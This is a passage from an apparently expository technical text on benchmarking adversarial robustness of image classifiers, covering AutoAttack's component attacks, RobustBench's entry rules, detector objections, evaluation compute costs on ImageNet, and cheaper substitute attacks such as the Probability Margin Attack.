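This made a large difference on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, because the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Targeted Auto-PGD with DLR lowered it to 41.16%. Croce and Hein also found that dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD with cross-entropy far more effective on this network.

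The margin loss (the highest wrong logit minus the correct one) doesn't vanish in this way, but it still depends on the scale of the logits. Across the models Croce and Hein tested, it was up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better.

### FAB and Square Attack

Auto-PGD looks for any mistake within the budget. FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and succeeds if that change fits the budget. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat. If the correct class leads by z_y − z_t, the smallest change to each colour value that reaches this flat boundary is

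(z_y − z_t) / ‖∇ₓ(z_y − z_t)‖,

where ‖·‖ adds up absolute values. With a lead of 2 and a gradient whose entries add up to 0.8, the attacker needs to change each value by 2.5 units, which is within a budget of 4/255. The real boundary is curved, so FAB moves, computes a new gradient and repeats the estimate.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes the colours inside randomly placed squares, starting with large ones, and keeps each change that brings the network closer to a mistake. It is usually weaker than the gradient attacks, but it works on networks whose gradients are useless.

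Combining attacks helps even when none of them fails outright. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with bilateral adversarial training, accuracy was 33.61% under targeted Auto-PGD and 31.19% under FAB. It fell to 29.35% under all four attacks together, because they succeeded on partly different images.

### The first large study

Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published deterministic networks with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 of them, and eight of those lost more than 30. Only a CIFAR-10 network by Qin and colleagues did not score lower than published, with 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original paper. Qin and colleagues had used an attack that needed much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

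The table gives robust accuracy after each attack alone, after all four, and as originally published.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
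| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 4/255 | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% | 33.38% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, total-size limit | 31.5% | 28.3% | 28.5% | 46.6% | 28.3% | 35.09% |

Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable single attack. Model accuracy under it was always less than 12 points above accuracy under the best attack on the same model, while under cross-entropy Auto-PGD the gap reached 89 points. Square Attack mattered most against k-winners-take-all, the activation function that makes the loss discontinuous, where FAB failed on every image.

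The study included only two ImageNet networks, both adversarially trained ResNet-50s from a public software library. Attacks on one had the usual limit on the change to each colour value. Attacks on the other had a limit of 3 on the Euclidean length of the whole change, with colour values scaled to between 0 and 1. An attacker who spreads that change evenly over the image can alter each colour value by about 2 units on the 0 to 255 scale, but can also concentrate the change in a few places.

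Accuracy was 5.8 points below the published figure for one network and 6.8 points below for the other. These corrections are moderate, and both networks kept real robustness. Targeted Auto-PGD broke almost all the images that the suite broke. At 4/255, the three other attacks broke only one more image out of 1,000, and under the total-size limit they broke no more. With 1,000 images, the standard error for an accuracy of 27.6% is about 1.4 points. RobustBench lists the first network at 29.22%, apparently on 5,000 images, since every score in its ImageNet table is a multiple of 0.02%.

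### Nine target classes out of 999

AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. Those nine are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet.

The targeted attacks use a fixed number of target classes so that the computation doesn't grow with the number of classes in the dataset. With nine targets, Auto-PGD takes 900 steps per image; trying all 999 wrong classes would take 99,900. The untargeted version of FAB is impractical on ImageNet because it needs a separate gradient for every class at each step.

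Targeting specific classes still strengthens the attack, even when only a few are tried. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 at 4/255, Auto-PGD with DLR left 32.0% accuracy after five untargeted restarts and 27.7% with nine target classes. By trying several classes separately, the MultiTargeted attack also found mistakes that an untargeted attack had missed.

Targeting only the highest-scoring classes assumes that these are the easiest to reach. That is plausible when the likely mistakes are similar dog breeds, but the score of a class ranked twentieth may rise faster as the image changes. The two untargeted attacks in the suite can still find such a class by chance. Croce and Hein did not report a run with more targets on ImageNet, so their results do not show how many mistakes the suite misses because of this limit.

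### RobustBench and its entry rules

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues run the evaluation independently of the people who submit a model. They also restrict which models can enter, to keep out designs that mask their gradients:

- **Gradients must generally not be zero.** Otherwise the tester needs a gradient-free attack, which is usually weaker, or a method such as BPDA, which is hard to standardise.
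- **The same image must always produce the same output.** A random network may classify an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, which complicates the definition of robust accuracy.
- **The network must not run an optimisation loop to classify an image.** Testing such a defence usually takes an attack with hand-crafted losses.

Feature denoising blocks meet all three conditions, but random resizing and diffusion purification do not, whether or not they offer any protection. Croce and colleagues accept that these conditions may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable scores to an open list with some badly inflated ones.

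RobustBench's ban on randomness is stricter than the original study, in which Croce and Hein tested nine randomised defences. They averaged the gradient over 20 draws and left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them. They measured lower accuracy than published for all nine defences, by more than 10 points in seven cases. RobustBench excludes such defences because adaptive attacks have shown that averaging is sometimes not enough.

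The leaderboard's rules do not exclude every defence whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates. They allowed k-winners-take-all, which had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, a classic sign of masked gradients. When they reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. The adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to about zero. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

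RobustBench therefore uses adaptive attacks to supplement AutoAttack. Anyone can submit one, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy found by any attack next to the AutoAttack score. The two are nearly equal for many adversarially trained networks. For one leading CIFAR-10 model, they are 66.56% and 66.58%.

The difference can be larger when a network has an unusual component. Bunzel lists a CIFAR-10 network that uses a component called MeanSparse as the most robust, at 75.28% under AutoAttack. In RobustBench's own documentation, which reports the best known figures, the same network has 73.10% and ranks second, behind one with 73.71%. A further attack evidently caused errors on images where AutoAttack had failed, enough to change which network ranked first.

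The leaderboard ranks complete models, so its scores don't isolate the effect of architecture. Its ImageNet table includes three ResNet-50s with different adversarial training, and their robust accuracy ranges from 26.24% to 34.96%. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scores 0%, and the highest score, 59.68%, belongs to a much larger transformer.

### Are the attacks too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack changes images so heavily that a simple detector can recognise them, so in practice a system could reject them before they did any harm. They also argue that the changes become easier to detect as resolution increases, so results on small CIFAR-10 images may not carry over to realistic photographs.

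Their detector computes the Fourier transform of an image, which describes how much fine and coarse pattern it contains, and passes the result to a standard classifier that separates clean images from attacked ones. A second version does the same with the network's feature maps. They measured how often an attack both fooled the network and escaped the detector:

success under detection = attack success rate × share of attacked images the detector misses.

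AutoAttack fooled the CIFAR-10 network on every image, but the feature-map detector missed only 0.33% of the attacked images. It missed 47.00% of those made with DeepFool, an older attack that looks for a very small change to the image. On ImageNet, the detector that used only the image missed 11.00% of AutoAttack images when the pictures were shrunk to 32 pixels and 4.33% at 64 pixels.

These two figures are weaker evidence about resolution than they appear, because a detector can miss fewer attacks by raising more alarms. Lorenz and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms. If their test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, these scores imply that the image-only detector wrongly flagged about 34% of clean images at 32 pixels and 39% at 64. The feature-map detector was far more accurate, with an F1 score above 99% at both sizes. However,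 the largest images they tested were 128 pixels wide, smaller than the usual ImageNet input.

Their networks also had no adversarial training. A tiny change can fool such a network, so an attack that uses the whole budget of 8/255 changes the image far more than necessary. Fooling an adversarially trained network usually takes a larger change, so even an attack that changes the image as little as possible should be easier to detect. Lorenz and colleagues still found AutoAttack easy to detect with smaller budgets, but they did not test the robust networks that RobustBench ranks.

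The more basic problem is that none of the attacks tried to avoid the detector. *SpectralDefense* (2021), which introduced the method, leaves open how well it works against an attacker who knows about it. According to *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), researchers mostly test detectors against attackers who have no information about them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors by including each detector in the attack's loss, so that each step moved the image towards being both misclassified and accepted as clean. Six of the ten were much less effective than believed even against attacks not designed to evade them. The same approach should be possible here, because the Fourier transform is differentiable and an attacker could replace a non-differentiable detector with a trained stand-in.

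Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes half as large. Suppose a detector accepts all clean images and its network labels them correctly. Suppose also that any image changed by up to 8/255 either triggers the detector or gets the correct label. If an attacker changes an image by up to 4/255, the defender can search all the images within 4/255 of the result for one that the detector accepts, and use the network's label for that image. At least one exists, because the clean original is within that range. Any accepted image in the search is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original in each colour value, so its label must be correct.

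The search would take far too long to run, but the argument helps check claims about detectors. A nearly perfect detector for ImageNet at 8/255 would imply a classifier that is almost as accurate under attack at 4/255 as on clean images. The best network in the RobustBench table drops from 78.62% accuracy on clean images to 59.68% under attack at 4/255. Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied robustness far beyond anything researchers had achieved.

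The objection is therefore not a good reason to replace AutoAttack with attacks that are harder to detect. Lorenz and colleagues are more convincing when they doubt that a benchmark score predicts security in use. Croce and colleagues also warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in a real system.

### Measuring the smallest successful change

A score at 4/255 does not measure robustness at 3/255 or 6/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single score with a curve. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change that fools the network on each image.

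Suppose the smallest successful changes an attack finds for five images are 1.2, 2.5, 3.8, 4.4 and 9 units. At a budget of 2, the attack fails on four images, so robust accuracy is 80%. At 4, it fails on two (40%), and at 8, on only one (20%). One set of results gives robust accuracy at every budget, whereas AutoAttack must be run separately for each. Each of these accuracies is an upper bound, because a better attack might find a smaller change.

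Scionis and colleagues start with an empty set of attacks and a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. At each stage, they add or extend whichever attack gives the largest reduction per additional query in the gap between the set's curve and the best curve that all their attacks together can produce. One of the attacks is a version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its perturbation budget after each success and expands it after each failure. They chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on 13 others.

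The 12,000-query set matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 test models when measured over the whole curve under the usual limit on each colour value. At the standard budgets, the results depended on the type of limit. The table shows robust accuracy for the five ImageNet networks in the test set, each named after the first author of the paper or software it comes from. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

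| ImageNet network | AutoAttack, 4/255 | New set, 4/255 | AutoAttack, Euclidean length 3 | New set, Euclidean length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Munoz | 53.9% | 54.1% | 20.3% | 15.5% |
| Engstrom | 32.2% | 33.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Salman | 39.1% | 39.6% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Singh, network 1 | 53.8% | 54.0% | 31.6% | 27.4% |
| Singh, network 2 | 53.0% | 53.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% |

At 4/255, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on all five networks, although it used fewer than half as many queries. Scionis and colleagues point out that they optimised their attacks for the whole curve rather than for this one budget. Under the Euclidean limit, their attacks were stronger every time, by up to 4.8 points. AutoAttack therefore overestimates how well these networks withstand changes under the Euclidean limit, when all of them were trained against the usual one.

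The curves also show that rankings depend on the budget. All ten ImageNet models in the study moved by at least two places as the per-value budget varied. But Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of models change order above 4/255, so most of the movement probably happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy counts for more. To avoid choosing a budget, they rank each model by the area under its curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. The score therefore depends on which models are compared.

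The new sets contain only white-box gradient attacks, with no gradient-free attack like Square Attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the sets can't reliably test defences that mask their gradients. On k-winners-take-all, for instance, gradient attacks alone would probably have missed much of the weakness that Square Attack exposed.

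## What a full test costs on ImageNet, and the shortcuts

AutoAttack doesn't need expert tuning, but it takes a lot of computation, nearly all of it used on images where the attack never succeeds. The most robust networks therefore take the most computation to test. On ImageNet, researchers often test only a sample of the images or switch to an attack that takes less computation, and either choice can change the result.

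### The bill for one network

A gradient step consists of one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation, so a step costs about as much as three forward passes. Under Croce and Hein's settings, an image that survives all four attacks goes through 1,900 gradient steps (1,000 of Auto-PGD and 900 of FAB). It then faces 5,000 queries from Square Attack, each of which is one forward pass. The total is

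1,900 × 3 + 5,000 = 10,700 forward passes.

Ordinary training takes one gradient step per image, so an epoch (one pass through all 1,281,167 training images) uses as much compute as about 3.84 million forward passes. Attacking 5,000 images would take 53.5 million forward passes if every image survived, as much compute as 14 epochs of training. Attacking all 50,000 validation images under the same condition would take as much as 139 epochs, while an ordinary ImageNet network often trains for only about 100.

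This estimate assumes that a FAB step takes one forward pass, but published counts suggest that it takes two. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, recorded the passes AutoAttack made on 5,000 ImageNet images. For one adversarially trained ResNet-50, they counted 13.78 million forward and 3.49 million backward passes. The attack left 34.66% accuracy, so 1,733 images survived. With one forward pass per FAB step, those images would account for only 12.0 million forward passes, and the images that failed early can't plausibly explain the other 1.8 million. With two, they account for 13.5 million, which leaves a sensible remainder. The corrected bill for a surviving image is:

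| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost in forward passes | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 300 | 3% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 900 | 900 | 2,700 | 23% |
| FAB, targeted | 1,800 | 900 | 3,600 | 31% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 43% |
| Total | 7,800 | 1,900 | 11,600 | 100% |

At this rate, testing 5,000 images would take 15 epochs if all of them survived, and testing 50,000 would take 151. Both figures are rough upper bounds, because images that fail early take much less compute. The ResNet-50 test actually took about 20.8 million forward passes, or 5.4 epochs, and the surviving images accounted for 97% of them. An undefended ResNet-50, which failed on every image, took only 0.3 epochs. For a network with 60% robust accuracy, the same 5,000 images would take about 9 epochs.

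FAB and Square Attack account for three quarters of the computation spent on a surviving image, yet on Croce and Hein's ImageNet ResNet-50 they found almost no adversarial examples that targeted Auto-PGD had missed. Most of the computation therefore serves as a safeguard against masked gradients. This safeguard rarely changes the result for a standard network with adversarial training, but it is more useful for a new architectural component, as Square Attack's results on k-winners-take-all showed.

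Trying every wrong class would take far more computation. Qin and colleagues tested only 1,000 images, but still left the MultiTargeted attack out of their ImageNet results because looping over 1,000 labels could take several days even on 50 GPUs. Repeating their untargeted attack, with its 20 starts of 200 steps, for 999 target classes would take about 4 million gradient steps per surviving image, about 2,100 times as many as AutoAttack uses.

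### How rare the test is

In July 2026, Bunzel counted 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. Only 30 were for ImageNet, and 98 were for CIFAR-10 under the usual limit on each colour value. The other 58 were for CIFAR-10 under a Euclidean limit or for CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images with 100 classes. Even the main CIFAR-10 list contained nothing published after 2024.

Researchers have run more than 30 full tests on ImageNet, since a leaderboard count misses tests that they ran on their own models and never submitted. Research on testing with less compute still relies mostly on small images. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested 35 CIFAR-10 and 12 CIFAR-100 networks in their main experiments. Their appendix adds seven robust ImageNet networks, all from one earlier paper.

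The computation needed for the test is only part of the explanation, because researchers must first train a robust network. Qin and colleagues took 36 hours on 128 Google TPU cores to adversarially train a ResNet-152 with 30 attack steps. Their own method took 7 hours on the same hardware. With 30 attack steps and one weight update per image, 110 epochs of adversarial training require about as much computation as 3,400 ordinary epochs, so even a test equivalent to 151 ordinary epochs would add only about 4%.

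Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that AutoAttack often takes longer than training. (The first author is Yong Xie, not the Cihang Xie who led the work on feature denoising.) That can be true of ordinary training or of adversarial training that uses little compute, but not of 30-step adversarial training. The test is a heavier burden for outsiders who want to compare many networks they did not train.

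Outsiders also need the weights to test a defence. When Croce and Hein asked for models, several authors did not reply or could not supply a model or even code. Where only code was available, Croce and Hein retrained the network. That is manageable on CIFAR-10, but the ResNet-152 in the feature denoising work took about two days to train on 128 GPUs. Nobody outside Kannan's group can check the 27.9% reported for logit pairing, because the group never released those models.

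The existing figures are hard to combine. Budgets range from 4/255 to 16/255, and even the two sets of white-box tests on the feature denoising networks used different targets and numbers of images. Image size also varies, and the logit-pairing model that Brendel and colleagues tested worked on 64-pixel images, which have about a twelfth as many colour values as the usual 224-pixel ones.

Scores can differ even when the attack and the budget are the same. AutoAttack scores at 4/255 for what appears to be the same ResNet-50 range from 27.6% in Croce and Hein's study to 32.2% in Scionis and colleagues' study. Different test images probably explain most of the gap, and different image preparation may explain some of it.

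### Testing on fewer images

The simplest way to save computation is to attack fewer images. The table gives the uncertainty for a network with 50% robust accuracy, where sampling error is largest, and the most computation the test could need if every attack failed.

| Images | Standard error | 95% margin | Ceiling on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points | 3 epochs |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 points | 15 epochs |
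| 50,000 | 0.2 points | ±0.4 points | 151 epochs |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. RobustBench appears to use a sample of 5,000, which is enough to estimate one network's robust accuracy fairly well. That looks too small to rank the leading networks, because their scores can be close. Four of the best in Xie, Zheng and colleagues' study have AutoAttack scores of 58.31%, 57.26%, 56.42% and 55.86%.

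These margins exaggerate the uncertainty of a comparison when both networks face the same images. Some photographs are easy for every network and others are hard for every network, and neither kind says anything about which network is better. Only the images on which the two networks differ matter. If b images survive only on network A and c survive only on network B, out of n in total, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

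√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

At 4/255, Qin and colleagues' network with denoising blocks was 0.8 points behind the one without them, and treating the samples as independent gave an interval from about −5.1 to +3.5 points. Now suppose that 26 images survived only with the blocks and 34 only without them. The standard error would be

√( 60 − 64/1,000 ) / 1,000 ≈ 0.77 points,

and the interval would run from about −2.3 to +0.7 points. That would rule out the gain of about 3 points that the blocks showed against random targets, without attacking a single extra image. The true overlap is unknown, but a published list of which images survived would let anyone make this calculation.

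Testing 1,000 images with a strong attack is usually more informative than testing 10,000 with a weak one, because more images can't make up for a weak attack.

### Taking fewer steps

Cutting the number of attack steps makes every network look more robust, but by different amounts. This can reverse a ranking. Qin and colleagues compared two versions of the same CIFAR-10 architecture, one with standard adversarial training and one with their own method:

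| Attack | Adversarial training | Qin and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step attack | 57.94% | 56.44% |
| Strong untargeted attack | 55.26% | 54.95% |
| MultiTargeted | 49.79% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training is 1.5 points ahead under the short attack but 3 points behind under MultiTargeted. The reversal is partly due to the choice of target classes as well as the number of steps, since adversarial training was still slightly ahead under the strong untargeted attack.

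Using fewer attack steps doesn't always change how the networks rank. In the original feature denoising tests, the gap between the networks was nearly the same after 10 steps as after 2,000. But the only way to know whether a short attack is enough is to run a long one on at least some of the images.

### Attacks that give up on hard images

Adaptive Auto Attack, by Liu and colleagues, runs PGD with the margin loss in several rounds. It changes the starting points and the set of images as it goes, to concentrate its steps where they are most likely to succeed.

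The attack chooses a starting point by drawing a random weight for each class and taking seven steps that raise the weighted sum of the class scores. These steps change the image so that the network's output is very different. After the first round, the attack adds up the weights for each class from all its successes, and later rounds favour weights with the same signs as these totals.

On most networks, successful starts had lowered the correct class's score and raised the wrong one's, as expected, but on a few they had raised the correct class's score. Liu and colleagues suspect that these few networks mask their gradients.

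Liu and colleagues attacked five networks with up to 2,000 steps per image and found that images the networks eventually misclassified tended to have higher losses during the attack than those they never did. The attack therefore sorts the images by loss before each new round and abandons those with the lowest. The abandoned share grows by 10 percentage points per round up to 90%, then more slowly to 97%. Part of the saved computation is used to lengthen runs on the remaining images from 25 steps to 50.

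The method counts an abandoned image as robust even though a different attack might have succeeded on it, so the final accuracy is still an upper bound. In practice, it seems to miss few successful attacks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack for every network, by about 0.1 points on average. It also won a 2021 competition with 1,681 teams, whose tests included two ImageNet defences.

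The advertised tenfold speed-up comes from the two CIFAR datasets, where the method used on average 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. The savings were about half as large on the seven robust ImageNet networks, with 4.5 to 5.7 times fewer forward passes and 2.4 to 2.9 times fewer backward passes. For the ResNet-50, the computation required fell from 5.4 epochs to 1.3, and accuracy was 34.64% instead of 34.66%, a difference of one image in 5,000.

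Much of the saving comes from omitting a gradient-free attack. Just leaving Square Attack out of AutoAttack would reduce the compute needed to test the ResNet-50 from 5.4 epochs to about 3.1. The speed-up is also smaller on networks with suspect gradients. On three CIFAR-10 defences whose published accuracy had been more than 20 points too high, it was about 2.7 times for forward passes and 1.5 times for backward passes.

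### The minimum-margin attack and DeepFool variants

*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports how long AutoAttack and its parts took on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. A 20-step PGD attack on the test set took 60 seconds, and the full suite with targeted attacks took 5,970 seconds, about 100 times as long. Square Attack alone took 3,768 seconds when run on every image.

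Their replacement tries the most likely wrong classes in order. For each target class t, it raises z_t − z_y, the difference between the target's score and the correct class's score, and stops as soon as one target succeeds. This combines the MultiTargeted idea with Auto-PGD's step-size rule. Gao and colleagues also compared the plain difference with six rescaled versions, using 20 steps on CIFAR-10. The plain version broke 5,219 of the 10,000 test images, and the scaling used in AutoAttack's DLR loss broke 5,078. However, the plain difference depends on the size of the logits, which is the weakness DLR was meant to remove.

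The claim that the attack takes 3% of AutoAttack's time refers to the cheapest version, with three target classes and 20 steps for each, compared with a form of AutoAttack whose attacks are untargeted. Against the full suite with targeted attacks, the figure is closer to 2% on CIFAR-10. But the cheap version is also weaker:

| Dataset | Full suite, targeted | 3 classes, 20 steps | 9 classes, 100 steps |
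|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 46.69% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.53% | 22.98% | 22.53% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 47.36% | 49.15% | 47.29% |

The longer version matches the full suite in 18% to 25% of the time. Gao and colleagues measured all these times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, not ImageNet. The time saving would probably carry over to ImageNet, because the number of target classes is fixed, however many classes the dataset has. The accuracy is less certain to carry over. On CIFAR-100, attacking three classes achieved 99.49% of the success of attacking all 99, but on ImageNet three classes would leave 996 untried.

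DeepFool, like FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error by treating the network as linear near the current image. It stops as soon as the real network makes a mistake. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) found that DeepFool usually changes the image more than necessary. On CIFAR-10, many of its changes still fooled the network after being shrunk by several per cent. The changes also tended to cross the decision boundary at a slant, although the shortest route to a boundary meets it at a right angle.

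SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the network misclassifies the image, then keeps only the part of the change that points along the gradient at that point. For example, if the change is (0.09, 0.12), with a length of 0.15, and the gradient points along the second direction, this correction leaves (0, 0.12), with a length of 0.12. If the network then classifies the image correctly again, DeepFool resumes from the corrected image.

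On CIFAR-10, the median length fell from 0.15 to 0.10, while the number of gradient computations rose from 14 to 32, which is still very few. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also report that adding the attack to AutoAttack makes the suite much faster. But SuperDeepFool minimises the Euclidean length of a change, so it can't replace a test at 4/255, the budget used for most ImageNet scores.

### The Probability Margin Attack

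Xie, Zheng and colleagues looked for a single attack strong enough to stand in for the whole suite, and tested it on ImageNet as well as on the CIFAR datasets. Their Probability Margin Attack uses the loss

L = p_max − p_y,

where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class and p_max is the highest probability among the wrong ones. The loss becomes positive when the network makes an error. Its gradient is

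∇ₓL = p_y ∇ₓ(−log p_y) + p_max ∇ₓ(log p_max).

The first term pushes the image away from the correct class, as ordinary cross-entropy does, and the second pulls it towards the leading wrong class. The margin loss, z_max − z_y, is the sum of the same two terms with equal weights. The only difference here is that the network's own probabilities set the weights.

Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the leading wrong class 0.3 and one other class 0.1. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the three logits up or down.

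| Loss | Correct class | Leading wrong class | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Margin | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Probability margin | −0.42 | +0.39 | +0.03 |

A quarter of cross-entropy's upward push on the wrong classes goes to the class in third place. With 1,000 classes, much of that push can go to labels that the attack will never reach. Among the wrong classes, the margin loss uses only the leading one, even when another would be easier to reach. The new loss also gives the other wrong classes a little weight, proportional to p_y − p_max, which falls to zero as the leading wrong class catches up with the true class. The attack can therefore try several classes at first and concentrate on the leading one later.

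The full attack takes 100 steps. The first 25 target only one of the two probabilities, either raising p_max or lowering p_y, and the other 75 use the complete loss. Within each stage, the step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and falls smoothly to zero. With the total fixed at 100 steps, one long run lowered accuracy more than several short ones. On an ImageNet transformer, accuracy was 52.82% with one run and 53.17% with five.

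The loss helped most on ImageNet. With Auto-PGD's step-size rule, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.22 points more than the best of the three older losses. The table shows five of the 11 ImageNet networks tested, all from RobustBench, at a budget of 4/255. The last column adds a targeted Auto-PGD attack.

| ImageNet network | PGD, cross-entropy | Probability Margin Attack | AutoAttack | Probability Margin Attack and targeted Auto-PGD |
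|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed classifier | 67.55% | 58.65% | 58.31% | 58.22% |
| Swin-L | 59.47% | 57.35% | 57.26% | 57.20% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.42% | 56.53% | 56.42% | 56.36% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2, modified | 51.02% | 49.06% | 48.96% | 48.93% |
| ConvNeXt-T, modified input layers | 51.20% | 47.70% | 47.60% | 47.56% |

Across all 11 networks, the single attack came within 0.08 to 0.34 points of AutoAttack. The two-attack combination was stronger than AutoAttack on every network, by 0.03 to 0.09 points.

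A test that takes little compute can be badly misleading. The mixed classifier, which blends the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, leads Swin-L by 8 points under 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, but by only 1 point under AutoAttack. PGD also puts the modified ConvNeXt-T narrowly ahead of the modified ResNet, and every stronger test reverses that order.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues report that the single attack takes about 3% of AutoAttack's running time and the combination about 25%. Counting passes gives nearly the same ratios. For an image that survives the attacks, the single attack's 100 gradient steps take 300 forward passes and the combination's 1,000 steps take 3,000, compared with 11,600 for AutoAttack. Their figure of 4,900 steps for AutoAttack does not match its published settings. In the only timing they report in seconds, the single attack took 718 seconds and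 AutoAttack took 22,328 on the same consumer GPU.

The combination needs less compute because it leaves out FAB and Square Attack, but those attacks help guard against masked gradients. The new loss's gradient can also vanish when a network's logits are very large, a problem DLR avoids. All the networks in the study came from RobustBench, whose entry rules exclude many designs with unusable gradients. The attack is a good substitute for AutoAttack on those networks, but for a new kind of layer it would be safer to use it as a first check.

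AutoAttack itself also misses some adversarial examples. Xie, Zheng and colleagues combined 17 attacks, including their own, against ten leading CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points below the AutoAttack score on nine of the networks and 0.99 points below it on the tenth, another mixed classifier. They did not repeat this experiment on ImageNet.

### A million photographs without labels

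A faster attack also let Xie, Zheng and colleagues test far more images than ImageNet's 50,000. They started with Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned web images, and removed placeholders and meaningless icons. They then measured how unusual each remaining image was, using features from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They kept the million images closest to the median as a test set called CC1M.

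These pictures have captions but no ImageNet labels, so the researchers used each network's own prediction on the clean picture as its label. An attack succeeds if it changes that prediction. They call the share of predictions that stay the same under attack "relative robustness".

Relative robustness is more lenient than ordinary robust accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 780 of 1,000 labelled images correctly and 570 of those stay correct under attack, so its robust accuracy is 57%. If the attack also leaves 40 of the 220 wrong predictions unchanged, relative robustness is 61%.

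Xie, Zheng and colleagues measured the relative robustness of five leading robust networks at 100 attack steps. It was above 59% on the ImageNet test images but below 19% on CC1M. They interpret the drop as a considerable gap between small-scale and large-scale testing, which reveals weaknesses in the broader performance of robust ImageNet networks.

The number of images can't explain the drop, because a random sample has the same expected accuracy as the full set. The paper's own results show that a sample would have been enough. AutoAttack would have needed several months for the full million images, so the researchers also compared attacks on a random 10,000. On that sample, the Probability Margin Attack gave scores 3.3 to 12.1 points lower than PGD with cross-entropy, nearly the same as the 3.6 to 11.9 points on the full million.

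The table gives the results on the 10,000 pictures beside the ordinary ImageNet scores. The ImageNet column uses true labels, and the CC1M columns use each network's own predictions.

| Network | ImageNet, AutoAttack | CC1M, PGD | CC1M, Probability Margin Attack | CC1M, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed classifier | 58.31% | 29.46% | 17.40% | 16.64% |
| Swin-L | 57.26% | 20.66% | 16.54% | 16.30% |
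| ConvNeXt-L | 56.42% | 20.26% | 16.92% | 16.78% |
| ConvNeXt-L, modified input layers | 55.86% | 22.76% | 18.00% | 17.58% |
| Swin-B | 54.30% | 22.24% | 16.64% | 16.54% |

The kind of picture is a much more likely cause. Many web images show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but the network has to choose one anyway. A photograph of a politician at a lectern might get almost equal scores for "suit" and "microphone", and a tiny change can then swap them. Neither answer is clearly wrong, so the swap is not an error in the usual sense. The correct class often has a larger lead on an ImageNet photograph of a terrier, and the attacker has to overcome that lead.

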